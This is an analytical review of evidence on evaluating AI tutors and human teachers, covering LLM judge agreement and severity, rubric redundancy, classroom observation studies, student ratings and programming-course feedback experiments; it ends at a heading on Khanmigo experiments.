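Other studies report less about how well the model's ratings agree with people's. In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash matched human experts on 89.8 percent of 300 cases, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model is a reliable proxy for human raters. That percentage is not corrected for chance agreement, which could be high here because all the replies came from three of the best models and most of them may have been good.

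LLM judges agree with human raters more closely on some qualities than on others. For *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with an average of 35 months' experience tutoring mathematics each rated 20 or 40 replies. The rank correlation between their ratings and an LLM judge's was 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was. *SocraticRepair* shows a similar pattern, with a kappa of 0.81 for technical correctness and 0.68 for whether the guidance progressed sensibly. A judge can find warmth or a wrong formula in the text itself, but to rate usefulness it has to work out what the student needed, which is also where human raters have the most trouble.

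### Severity and changing judges

Language-model judges can agree with people about which dialogues succeeded and still use very different standards. In *MisconceptDialogue*, judges from different model families had an intraclass correlation near zero. This statistic estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the dialogues rather than from differences between raters or random error. *MisconceptDialogue* attributes the low figure to differing standards because all four judges closely tracked the human majority.

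Sunkavalli measured such differences, although on essays rather than tutoring. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and the harshest scored them 189 points below. Correlation can't detect this difference because it stays the same if a judge takes 200 points off every essay. On English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent.

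Severity also changed when companies updated their models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A developer who scored last year's tutor with one version and this year's with the next could easily conclude that the tutor had got worse when the judge had just become harsher. Sunkavalli suggests rescoring a fixed set of work whenever the judge changes. In his data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts.

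If the same version of a judge scores two tutors, most of its severity cancels out. Some may remain, because the models scored better work more harshly on two of the four sets of English essays, and this pattern would shrink the gap between a good tutor's score and a poor one's. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge gives a more stable result but doesn't remove its severity. Adjusting the models' scores with 100 human-scored essays reduced their typical error on the Brazilian exam from 191 points to 160, so most of the disagreement with people came from something other than severity.

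### Helpfulness as a substitute for pedagogy

A developer who asks a judge only how helpful each reply is, instead of using the pedagogy rubric, could miss the difference between Tutor A and Tutor B. The rubric items on mistakes and answers show that difference clearly.

If Tutor A answers a student's question at once and Tutor B gives the student a useful next step, a judge can reasonably call both helpful. Two judges can also reasonably disagree about which is more helpful, because the word doesn't specify whether the student wants an answer or needs to learn. According to Ai2, the tutors have a related problem, because companies train language models to be helpful and a helpful assistant tends to do the hard part for the user.

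Telling a tutor what the evaluation rewards can correct this. When Ai2 added this information to the prompts in TutorMoments, the models adapted much better to what each moment required, but they also relied on a fairly narrow set of moves. A judge that scores one message at a time would have no basis for penalizing a good move that the tutor uses constantly.

### How many qualities does a rubric measure?

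A rubric with many dimensions is meant to give a detailed profile of a tutor. *Geist in the Machine*, by Liam Magee, uses principal component analysis to test how far the scores on one such rubric vary separately. An LLM judge had scored 1,584 tutor turns on 14 dimensions, such as relevance, personalisation and productive struggle.

Principal component analysis replaces the 14 scores with 14 components, each a weighted sum of the original scores. The first component captures as much of the variation between turns as possible. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as it can while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component would capture about 7 percent of the variation if the 14 dimensions were unrelated, and all of it if they always rose and fell together.

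In Magee's data the first component captured 80.7 percent, and the average correlation between two dimensions was 0.776. These two figures are nearly the same finding. When every pair of k dimensions has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With k = 14 and r = 0.776, the formula gives 79.2 percent, so the 80.7 percent figure adds little information beyond the average correlation.

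One overall score therefore contains most of the information in the 14 separate scores. The scores may move together because the judge applied one general impression to every dimension, because the dimensions overlap in meaning, or both. Overlap is likely here because Claude proposed the dimensions in response to prompts, without a systematic review of research on teaching.

A third possibility is that the sample mixed good tutors with bad ones. Suppose half the turns come from a tutor that averages 2 on every dimension, and half from one that averages 4. Within each tutor, the 14 scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the tutors adds a variance of 1 to every dimension and the independent variation adds 0.25, so any two dimensions have a correlation of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The first component then captures 81 percent of the variation, almost the same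 share as in Magee's data, even though the dimensions are unrelated within each tutor. His experiments compared prompts that produced very different scores, so mixing could account for part of the result. Subtracting each tutor's average before the analysis would show how much of the result it explains.

A component's share of the variation also doesn't measure its importance. If 20 tutor turns in 1,000 teach a false rule in an otherwise excellent way, accuracy will hardly affect the first component, but a school would still want to know about those 20. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) gives an example from outside education. Its five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60, which suggests two or three underlying qualities, but each criterion still added distinct information to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work.

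Magee's experiments used no human tutors, learners or judges, so the 80.7 percent can't show how many qualities teachers distinguish when they use a rubric. Teachers may well have the same problem. When Sunkavalli compared language models with two human raters on the same essays and traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human, although his first comparison had suggested that models show more halo than trained human raters. Google could run the same analysis on its reviewers' individual ratings, after removing the differences between tutors, to see whether a general impression explains Gemini's nearly equal scores on the five principles.

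### Separating what a tutor perceives, does and elicits

The analysis contributed to a redesign of the rubric. A review of existing frameworks, including MRBench and ICAP, had also found that the old rubric mixed up what the tutor perceives about the learner, what it does in response, and what reasoning it elicits. The new rubric separates these three, as the earlier framework GuideEval does, and has eight dimensions instead of 14.

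| Group | Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Noticing the learner's specific state | 15% |
| Perception | Accuracy of the content | 10% |
| Orchestration | Quality of the response as teaching | 15% |
| Orchestration | Probing the learner's reasoning | 15% |
| Orchestration | Adapting from turn to turn | 10% |
| Execution | Setting a productive level of difficulty | 10% |
| Execution | Intellectual honesty | 10% |
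| Recognition | Treating the learner as a thinker in their own right | 15% |

The distinction is useful when rating responses to the sign error. Tutor A perceives the problem correctly, since it explains that all four terms are negative, but it elicits nothing from the student. A tutor that asked a probing question about the size of the answer would elicit the student's thinking but misperceive the problem. The two tutors could receive the same score for handling mistakes, although their developers would need to fix different things.

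But the table doesn't follow the distinction closely. Probing the learner's reasoning is listed under orchestration, and the third group is named execution in the table but elicitation in the accompanying text. Accuracy, which the old rubric lacked, is listed under perception, where it fits oddly. The redesign also scores whether the tutor tries to elicit reasoning. Whether the tutor succeeds depends on the learner's next message, which a separate rubric covers. Its lowest level is for a learner who paraphrases the tutor, and its highest is for one who challenges the tutor's framing.

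Scores from the new rubric correlated at 0.996 with those from the previous version on the same replies. The shorter rubric therefore ranks replies almost identically, but this doesn't show that its eight dimensions are more distinct than the old 14, because the correlation would be just as high if all eight measured one general impression. The redesign also cut the rubric for whole conversations from six dimensions to three, because scores from the six-dimension version correlated at 0.907 with those for single turns. The remaining three cover the arc of the session, how the tutor adapts during it and how it ends, which a judge can't see in a single message.

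This overlap shows up only in the ratings, so checking the wording for duplicates would have missed it. Aich and colleagues detect redundancy by looking for items with very similar text, which worked well on duplicates they had planted themselves. But "relevance" and "personalisation" are worded differently and can still receive the same scores. Asking a language model to inspect the rubric is also unreliable. When Aich and colleagues asked one to name the fault in each of 540 rubrics, it recognised only 18 percent of the sound ones as sound.

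### Why agreement is not validity

Magee's experiments also include a case in which judges agreed that certain prompts improved the tutors, but their agreement did not indicate how much the learners would change. The prompts told tutors to treat the learner as an independent thinker and build on what the learner said. Three judges from different companies scored tutors built on three models, and the prompts raised the tutors' scores in all nine combinations, by 1.34 to 1.92 SD. The learners' scores rose by 1.20 SD on the weakest model but by only 0.16 to 0.25 SD on the two stronger ones. The learners were simulated, and real students might have responded more.

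Raters can agree because they share a definition of good teaching, even if that definition is wrong. *SLOW* (Wei, Li and Jiang, 2026) evaluated a tutor that diagnoses the student's state and then picks one thing to work on. Two experts and an LLM judge scored replies in 100 cases on seven dimensions. The experts' intraclass correlation was 0.78, and the rank correlation between the human and LLM ratings was 0.72. The rubric rewards a single small next step and penalises offering a choice of several, which suits a tutor built to choose one focus. Wei and colleagues also gave the rubric to the competing tutors, so the comparison was a fair test of which tutor could satisfy it. But if students learn more when they choose between two approaches, the experts and the LLM judge would be wrong and still agree just as closely.

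The final scores in that study give equal weight to human and LLM ratings. If humans and LLMs make independent errors, some of those errors will cancel, but errors they share, such as a preference for fluent replies, will remain.

Even a judge that agrees well with experts can differ from them in its relation to learning, because correlations don't carry over from one pair of measures to the next. Suppose experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with how much students learn, and a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.72 with the experts'. Multiplying the two gives 0.22, which is the judge's correlation with learning if the judge has no information about learning beyond what it shares with the experts. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from

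0.3 × 0.72 − √((1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.72²)) = −0.45

to 0.88, the result with a plus sign in place of the minus. The extremes are unlikely, but the judge could plausibly be a better guide to learning than the experts or of no use at all.

According to *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), a study of an introductory AI course, a developer can use an automated measure of scaffolding to see whether a new prompt changed the help that students received, but needs results from students to see whether the change improved their learning.

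## Rubrics for human teachers and what they predict

Researchers have spent decades comparing ratings of human teachers with their students' test results. Trained observers' scores weakly predict how much students learn, while university students' ratings of their instructors may not predict it at all.

### Two instruments for observing lessons

Two widely used instruments are Charlotte Danielson's Framework for Teaching and the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which Robert Pianta and colleagues developed at the University of Virginia. Observers can use either in any school subject, in person or on video.

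Danielson's framework describes four levels for each aspect of teaching and gives an example of each. These are the levels for using questions and discussion.

| Level | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory | Mostly recitation, as when a teacher points to a slide and asks what it says |
| Basic | A mix of higher-order questions and questions with one correct answer |
| Proficient | Mostly open-ended questions, such as what might have happened if the American colonies had lost their war of independence |
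| Distinguished | The same, but students also put higher-order questions to one another |

Google's item on asking questions covers only the tutor's questions, whereas a teacher reaches Danielson's top level only if the students start asking good questions too.

CLASS has a seven-point scale, with descriptions of low, middle and high scores. One of its dimensions is quality of feedback. A teacher who only tells students whether they are right scores low, and one who follows up with exchanges that make students explain their thinking scores high. By this standard, the human tutor's reply to the sign error, "Not quite", is poor feedback. Tutor B's question about signs could start a good exchange, and an observer who scores 15 minutes of teaching at a time can see whether it does.

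### How many lessons an observer needs to see

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, tested these two instruments and three others in six American school districts. Its *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) draws on 7,491 videos of lessons by 1,333 volunteer teachers of grades 4 to 8. About 900 raters scored the videos. For most of the instruments, candidates first had to match experts' scores on a set of test videos, and the 23 percent who failed twice could not take part. Raters also had to pass a shorter test at the start of every shift.

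Even with these precautions, one rater's score for one lesson was a poor measure of how well a teacher taught in general. The MET project divided the variation in overall Danielson scores into five parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between teachers | 37% |
| Which class the teacher was teaching | 4% |
| Which lesson it was | 10% |
| Raters' general severity or leniency | 6% |
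| Everything else, mainly raters' disagreements about particular lessons | 43% |

Only the first part is useful for judging teachers, so a single score has a reliability of 0.37. Averaging shrinks the other parts. If four raters each score a different lesson with the same class, the last three parts shrink to a quarter of their size:

reliability = 37 / (37 + 4 + 10/4 + 6/4 + 43/4) = 0.66.

The project's own figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.67. Training seems to have mostly eliminated differences in how strict raters were overall, which account for only 6 percent of the variation. But raters who were equally strict on average still often disagreed about a given lesson.

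Adding lessons improves the reliability of a teacher's score more than adding raters to the same lesson. On CLASS, differences between teachers account for 31 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between a teacher's lessons account for 27 percent. With only one lesson, reliability cannot exceed 31 / (31 + 27) = 0.53, however many raters watch it, whereas four raters watching four lessons give a reliability of 0.63. If AI tutors vary as much from one conversation to the next, a developer with 300 reviews to assign will learn more about a tutor from 300 conversations with one reviewer each than from 100 conversations with three each. Some conversations still need a second reviewer to measure how far reviewers agree.

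Scores for single aspects of teaching are less reliable than overall scores. Danielson's item on questioning has a reliability of 0.15 after one lesson and 0.38 after four, so a school that tells a teacher to work on questioning after one visit is reacting mostly to chance.

The project also found that teachers who scored high on one aspect of teaching tended to score high on the others, as tutors did when an LLM judge scored them in *Geist in the Machine*. When scores were averaged by teacher, a single component accounted for 91 percent of the variation in Danielson scores, 73 percent in CLASS scores and 46 percent in scores on the Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI), a specialist instrument. The project could not tell whether good teaching practices occur together or whether observers can keep track of only a few things at once.

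### Observation scores and students' gains

To compare these scores with learning, the project estimated each teacher's value-added. A statistical model predicts each student's end-of-year test score from the previous year's score, characteristics such as family poverty, and the average starting level of the class. A teacher's value-added is how far the students score above or below their predictions, on average. If the model predicts that a class will finish 0.10 SD above the district average and the class finishes 0.25 SD above it, the teacher's value-added for that year is 0.15 SD.

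These estimates are noisy, since one disruptive student or a flu outbreak can affect a whole class. The correlation between a teacher's value-added in one year and the next was 0.48 in mathematics and 0.20 in English. The project compared a teacher's observation scores with the gains of the teacher's previous class, not those of the class in the videos, because a lively class might impress the raters and learn quickly whoever taught it.

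| Instrument | Correlation with mathematics gains | After correcting for noise in the gains |
|---|---|---|
| UTOP (mathematics and science) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| CLASS | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Danielson | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| MQI (mathematics) | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The UTOP figures come from a smaller group of teachers, so its lead may not be real. All the correlations are positive but weak. Measurement error, which shrinks correlations, explains only part of the weakness. Correcting the Danielson figure for noise in the observation scores as well raises it only from 0.18 to about 0.22 (0.18 / √0.67). *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (Guarino and Stacy, 2012) likewise describes the scores as "weakly though positively related" to value-added.

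The MET project expressed the result in months of schooling, a more appealing unit for policymakers. In mathematics, students of teachers in the top quarter on Danielson's framework gained about 2.7 months more than students of teachers in the bottom quarter. With 0.25 SD counted as nine months of schooling, 2.7 months is 0.075 SD, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

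The choice of test also affected the results. The difference between the top and bottom quarters was only 0.6 months on state English tests, but the relationship was much stronger on a reading test that required written answers. According to the project, this may be because the state tests often had only multiple-choice questions about reading and so missed the writing that many teachers taught. A rubric can therefore seem to be a weak predictor of learning because the test covers little of what the rubric rewards.

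The best guide to a teacher's future gains was the teacher's past gains. Adding student surveys to the Danielson scores widened the gap in mathematics between the top and bottom quarters to 4.8 months, and adding value-added from other students widened it to 7.6. Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers*, predicted teachers' gains from all three measures together. With the other two in the model, the Danielson scores made a statistically significant contribution only for English in grades 6 to 8. (The lead author is Thomas Kane, an economist, not the Kane who treats validation as an argument.)

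### Why the project assigned classes at random

Value-added models can adjust only for what schools record about students. Some teachers in the project's schools received the highest-scoring students year after year. If a head teacher also gives the most motivated students to a favourite teacher every year, that teacher will have a high value-added estimate and probably orderly lessons that impress observers. The observers' scores would then predict gains without measuring the quality of the teaching.

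In the project's later phase, schools drew up class lists for groups of teachers who taught the same subject and grade, and analysts at the RAND Corporation randomly assigned the lists to teachers. Kane and colleagues had used earlier data to predict how much each teacher's next class would gain, and they compared those predictions with the actual gains.

Many students did not stay with the teacher they drew, because they moved away, changed classes or attended schools that ignored the lists. In Dallas 66 percent stayed, but in Memphis only 27 percent did. Comparing students by their actual teachers would have brought back the original problem, so Kane and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences created by the random draw. Suppose students who drew a teacher rated one unit higher ended up, on average, with a teacher rated only 0.3 units higher, and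 scored 0.27 units higher on the test. Dividing 0.27 by 0.3 gives 0.9 as the effect of actually having a teacher rated one unit higher.

An estimate of 1 would mean that students gained exactly as much as predicted. The estimate was 0.96 for the three measures combined (95 percent confidence interval 0.71 to 1.20). It was 0.81 for a prediction based on Danielson scores and the teacher's experience and degrees (interval about 0.23 to 1.38).

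The estimate of 0.81 means that when the scores predicted one class would finish 0.05 SD ahead of another, it finished about 0.04 SD ahead on average. Kane and colleagues had already shrunk the predictions to allow for the weak relationship between scores and gains, so the estimate shows that small predicted differences were real, not that scores and gains were strongly correlated. Many individual teachers did much better or worse than predicted.

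The experiment is good evidence that highly rated teachers cause slightly more learning than others in the same school. It doesn't show that the rated practices are the cause. A teacher who asks open-ended questions may also know more mathematics or prepare more carefully. If that explains the extra learning, coaching other teachers to ask such questions would raise their scores without helping their students. The same could happen to a developer who trains an AI tutor to satisfy a rubric.

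### Student ratings and the feeling of learning

Universities rely less on trained observers and more on students, who rate their instructors in a questionnaire near the end of a course. To check these ratings against learning, researchers use courses with many sections, in which different instructors teach the same material and all students take the same exam. If students learn more from instructors they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam scores.

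In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which universities have cited ever since to defend their questionnaires. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies produced most of this result. A correlation from only five sections must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals prefer to publish significant results. Two studies from 1953, each with five sections of an introductory psychology course, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. The largest study, with 190 sections, found a correlation of 0.04.

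Allowing for the effect of small studies reduced Cohen's estimate to 0.27. Uttl and colleagues then collected a new set of 97 studies, with a simple pooled average of 0.23 if the true correlation can vary between studies and 0.16 if it can't. They conclude that the larger studies show little or no relationship and that universities may want to stop judging teaching by these ratings. Corrections for missing studies depend on assumptions about what journals left out, so a small positive correlation remains possible. Few of the studies assigned students to sections at random, which adds further doubt. Even a correlation of 0.2 would be far too weak a basis for deciding whom to promote.

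The MET project had more success with younger students. Its survey asked about specific features of a class, such as whether students used time well and treated the teacher with respect. In the random-assignment phase, predictions from the survey were about as accurate as those from observers' scores. Children may be better at describing what happens in a class every day than university students are at judging how effective an instructor is, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

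Google cites an experiment that Louis Deslauriers and colleagues published in 2019 to explain why its role-players were less impressed than its reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned students in an introductory physics course at Harvard to one of two versions of the same class. In one, an instructor gave a polished lecture and worked through sample problems. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups, and the instructor then explained the solutions. The students switched versions for a second class on another topic. After each class, they rated how much they had learned and then took a test.

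Students scored higher on the test after the active class but felt they had learned more from the lecture. Both differences were about half an SD. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to effort, because students who struggled with a problem took this as a sign that they were learning badly. A fluent lecture also makes it harder for listeners to notice what they haven't understood.

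The result makes Google's explanation plausible, since a tutor that asks questions also makes students struggle. But the experiment measured learning immediately after class, so it can't show how much of the advantage lasted.

### Automated ratings of teachers' and tutors' talk

Software can now rate far more teaching than human observers could watch. M-Powering Teachers, a program by Dorottya Demszky and colleagues, gives instructors feedback on how often they build on what students say. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* describes a randomised trial with 1,136 instructors on an online programming course, in which the feedback increased this behaviour by 13 percent. The trial shows that automated ratings can change how people teach, but the 13 percent is an increase in the rated behaviour, not in what students learned.

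*AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* also compares ratings in training with ratings in practice. Eighty-six undergraduates who tutored middle-school students in mathematics over video completed six short lessons on skills such as praising effort and reacting to errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored transcripts of their real sessions, first for whether the tutor had an opportunity to use a skill and then for whether the tutor used it well. For reacting to errors, tutors failed if they gave the answer or pointed out the mistake directly, and passed if they asked the student to explain or think again.

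Tutors who scored one SD higher in training scored 0.25 SD higher in their sessions. Correlations for individual skills ranged from −0.02 for reacting to errors to 0.28 for giving praise, and only two of the six were statistically significant. Reacting to errors was also the skill on which tutors improved most during training, by 25 percent. They evidently learned the answers expected in the lesson, but those who learned them best were no better at reacting to a real student's errors. This may be because the lessons pointed out the mistake, while in a live session tutors had to notice it themselves.

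Even the 0.25 SD is hard to interpret. Gemini scored both the tutors' written answers in training and their sessions, so if it tends to score certain phrases highly, that would strengthen the relationship between the two. Written answers did predict session scores better than multiple-choice answers. This could be because writing an answer resembles real tutoring, or because Gemini gives the same wording high scores in both places. Researchers checked its session scores against human ratings on only 10 transcripts. With so few, changing one label could raise kappa from 0.38 to 0.74.

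Tutors' session scores rose slightly after the training, with the share of opportunities they handled well increasing from 65.5 to 68.1 percent. But scores had been rising gradually throughout the semester, and the analysis found no jump when the training took place. The study did not measure what the middle-school students learned, so its result links one rating of tutoring to another, whereas the MET project linked ratings to test scores.

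### From classrooms to AI tutors

Observers rarely see a teacher more than a few times a year, so chance variation between lessons can distort their ratings. A developer can almost eliminate this problem for an AI tutor by having an LLM judge rate thousands of sessions. But the ratings still reflect that judge's bias, whereas the MET project spread its videos over hundreds of raters, so each rater's bias had little influence.

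Random assignment is also easier with AI tutors, because software can assign each student to a tutor by chance, with no head teacher to overrule it. But the MET project could study more than a thousand teachers, while only a few AI tutors are in wide use, too few to estimate the correlation between ratings and learning gains precisely.

The size of the effects may not carry over to AI tutors either. A teacher works with a class for most of a year, yet a large difference in ratings went with a small difference in test scores. An AI tutor that a student uses for half an hour a week has much less chance to affect an end-of-year exam score. A test of exactly what the tutor taught could show larger effects, but it would be a weaker measure of the student's wider progress.

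The biggest difference may be that students can ignore an AI tutor more easily than a teacher in the same room. They can close the window, paste the question into another chatbot or type "idk" until the answer appears. Suppose Tutor A's explanations give every student a gain of 0.2 SD. Students who stay with Tutor B and answer its questions gain 0.3 SD, but 40 percent leave at the first question and gain nothing. Tutor B's average gain is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 SD, so Tutor A teaches more overall, even though Tutor B is better for the students who stay and answer.

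## Rated feedback and student behaviour in a programming course

In a programming course, each new version of a student's code shows how the student responded to the tutor's last piece of advice. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* compares two AI tutors using these code histories from CS 61A, an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. An LLM judge gave both tutors high marks for pedagogy, but students acted on more of one tutor's advice than the other's.

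### Two prompts for the same model

About 1,000 students take CS 61A each semester. They write short Python programs and run them through an autograder, software that shows which tests the code passes and fails. They can resubmit as often as they like, and after each failed attempt an AI tutor sends them a message.

Both tutors ran on GPT-4. The first, used in Fall 2024, received the problem, the student's current and earlier code, and the autograder's output. *61A Bot Report* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this tutor's prompt, which instructed the model to give no answers or code and to write a sentence or two at most. The second, used in Fall 2025, picked the student's likely misconceptions from a list written by instructors and then wrote a message about them.

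The researchers sampled ten problems, two from each of the first five assignments. Their data include 3,188 submissions by 681 students in 2024 and 7,047 by 958 students in 2025. GPT-4.1 labelled the tutors' messages on MRBench's eight dimensions. The researchers kept MRBench's desired labels, except that they accepted a neutral tone as well as an encouraging one.

| Messages with the desired label | First tutor | Second tutor |
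|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Locates the mistake | 90.0% | 95.8% |
| Does not reveal the answer | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Provides guidance | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Makes the next step clear | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Fits what the student wrote | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Has an acceptable tone | 100% | 100% |
| Sounds natural | 99.6% | 99.9% |

No dimension differs by more than six points, and the researchers conclude that pedagogy scores do little to distinguish between tutors that are already good. However, the share of messages that revealed the answer fell from 6.05 percent to 0.35 percent, a seventeenfold drop that would matter a great deal to an instructor worried about copying.

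Two people labelled only 20 interactions to check the judge's labels. The average kappa was 0.76 between the two people, 0.65 between one of them and the judge, and 0.44 between the other and the judge. Because pass rates were so high, those 20 interactions probably included very few failures.

### Tracing advice into the code

To measure what students did with the advice, GPT-4.1 compared the code before and after each message, sentence by sentence. It decided whether the sentence had influenced the student's edit and, if so, whether the student had made the suggested change correctly. Each message then gets two scores:

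use score = sentences the student used / all sentences in the message,

success score = sentences the student applied correctly / sentences the student used.

Suppose a student's program should return the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, but it stops at n − 1 and prints the result. The tutor writes four sentences: "You're close. Your loop ends too early. Check which numbers your range includes. The problem asks you to return the total, not print it." The student correctly replaces the print command but changes the loop so that it runs one number too far. Three of the four sentences influenced the edit, so the use score is 75 percent. The student applied only one of those three correctly, so the success score is 33 percent.

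Without "You're close", the use score would have been 100 percent for the same edit. Praise therefore lowers the score, and part of any gap between two tutors could come from how much they pad their messages. If a student ignores every sentence, the success score is zero divided by zero, a case the paper's formula doesn't cover. Counting such messages as failures would make the success score rise automatically whenever the use score does.

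| Assignment | Use, first tutor | Use, second tutor | Success, first tutor | Success, second tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 32.6% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 82.4% | 49.0% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 86.3% | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 84.9% | 47.7% | 52.7% |

Students used more of the second tutor's advice on every assignment, by 9 to 21 points. Success rose by 30 points on the first assignment and 19 on the second, did not change significantly on the third and fifth, and fell by almost 5 points on the fourth.

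The lower success score on assignment 4 does not necessarily mean that the second tutor's advice was worse. Multiplying the average use and success scores gives a rough estimate of the share of all advice that students applied correctly, and this estimate rises from 44 to 48 percent. If a tutor's advice leads struggling students to attempt changes they would otherwise have skipped, some will get them wrong, which lowers the success score even as more students fix their code.

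Messages with the desired labels had higher use scores under both tutors, which is some evidence that the labels identify advice students can act on. But students mostly applied these messages no more correctly than the others. The clear exception was revealing the answer, where the undesired messages had higher success scores. When the first tutor gave the answer away, the average success score was 67.8 percent, against 50.9 percent when it did not. For the second tutor the scores were 79.4 and 53.0 percent, although it gave the answer away in only about 25 messages (0.35 percent). Students had probably copied the answers. Training a tutor to maximise the success score would therefore reward it for giving answers away.

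### Which scores track what students find helpful?

Students could rate each message on a five-point scale, from "misleading or wrong" to "helpful, all fixed". The researchers counted the top two points as helpful and fitted three logistic regressions to predict the log-odds of a helpful rating. One had the pedagogical labels as predictors, another had the use and success scores, and the third had both. All three also included the semester.

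In the pedagogy model, guidance was the only label with a significant effect (coefficient 0.444). In the engagement model, the scores for use (0.420) and success (0.187) were both significant. A coefficient of 0.420 means that using every sentence of a message, instead of none, multiplies the odds of a helpful rating by e^0.420, or 1.52. If 70 percent of messages would otherwise be rated helpful, as in Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues' earlier data, this raises the share to 78 percent. Providing guidance has almost the same effect.

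The researchers conclude that engagement is more strongly associated with perceived helpfulness than pedagogy is, but their figures for overall fit don't support this. Pseudo R², which runs from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect prediction), was 0.0048 for pedagogy, 0.0047 for engagement and 0.0064 for both together. The engagement model used two scores instead of seven labels, and its coefficients hardly changed in the combined model, so engagement is the more economical predictor. But neither set of measures predicts well which messages students will like.

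In the combined model, identifying the mistake was associated with fewer helpful ratings (coefficient −0.524). The researchers suggest that students want to know what to do next and find it less helpful to hear only what is wrong. Since nearly all messages identified the mistake, this result depends on the few that did not. The ratings are also a biased sample, because students rated only about 38 percent of the submissions and probably rate more generously when their code has just started working.

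### Edits that students would have made anyway

The use score measures whether a student's edit matches the tutor's advice, but students sometimes make the right edit without the tutor's help. They can use the autograder's output, ask classmates or turn to other chatbots, which they may do even if the course forbids it, so the judge can't distinguish a student who followed the advice from one who never read it.

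In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) studied a Python course with 215 participating students. They randomly assigned failed submissions to receive a short AI-written hint, an AI-written test that the code should fail, or no AI feedback. GPT-4.1 rated 92.5 percent of a sample of hints as helpful. However, the student's next submission passed more tests in 34.5 percent of cases after a hint and 31.4 percent after no AI feedback, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Students who received hints were more likely to solve the problem eventually (odds ratio 2.33), but Heickal and Lan caution that this is only an association, because hints appeared only after failures.

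A similar control group would improve the Berkeley measure. The tutor could write messages for some students but withhold them, and the judge could score those students' next edits against the unseen advice. If the use score were 60 percent for advice nobody had read, a score of 80 percent for advice students had read would be much weaker evidence that they used it.

Random assignment would also address the study's largest weakness, which is that the two tutors served different students a year apart. The second group may have been better prepared or more used to working with AI. According to Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, Berkeley's ethics board does not allow a course to give a tool to some students and withhold it from others. The board may be more willing to approve a comparison of two versions of a tutor within one semester, which the Berkeley researchers plan to do.

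Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, tested AI feedback in an online web-development course. For each assignment, the software randomly gave a student one of three kinds of feedback or none. Feedback that listed up to three problems, explained them and suggested next steps cut the time to a correct solution by about 11 percent. Feedback that only described the problems cut it by about 18 percent, and feedback that explained a single problem and its next step cut it by 19 percent. Descriptions without a next step would score lower on MRBench's actionability dimension, but here they seem to have worked at least as well as the fullest feedback. These figures cover only assignments that students solved within 30 minutes, so they leave out anyone who gave up.

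How the software presents feedback also matters. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026) compared three designs in successive groups totalling 13,037 university students. The estimated probability that students took up the AI's comments was 14.1 percent when the software only displayed them, and 26.2 percent when it had students select suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss them with the AI. When students had to start the discussion themselves, the probability was 0.1 percent. A low use score can therefore result from how the software presents the feedback, even when the feedback itself is good.

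### From the next edit to the exam

The Berkeley study did not test what students could later do alone, and its researchers say that perceived helpfulness is no substitute for such a test. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues had found that after the first tutor was introduced, most students finished homework in 25 to 50 percent less time than students in earlier years. They made no claim about learning, because the exams varied too much between semesters. The tutor could have saved students time by reducing pointless frustration or by removing useful practice.

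*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) classified 16,851 ChatGPT responses to 203 students in an artificial intelligence course at another university, and looked at what each student wrote next. Students continued productively, for instance by applying the advice or asking a meaningful question, after 82.4 percent of responses that checked their work and 62.7 percent of direct answers. The overall association between response type and what students did next was weak (Cramér's V of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1). Students who ask to have their work checked have also usually done some already, which may explain part of the difference.

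*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* follows what appear to be the same 203 students to their exams. The amount of help in a response was associated with how students continued the conversation. But it added little to predictions of their scores on three later exams once the researchers accounted for students' earlier achievement and behaviour in the conversations. More than 95 percent of the responses explained or solved the problem outright, so the data contain few examples of the restrained tutoring that scores well on rubrics. The study can't show whether more of that tutoring would have raised exam scores.

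### Live experiments on Khanmigo

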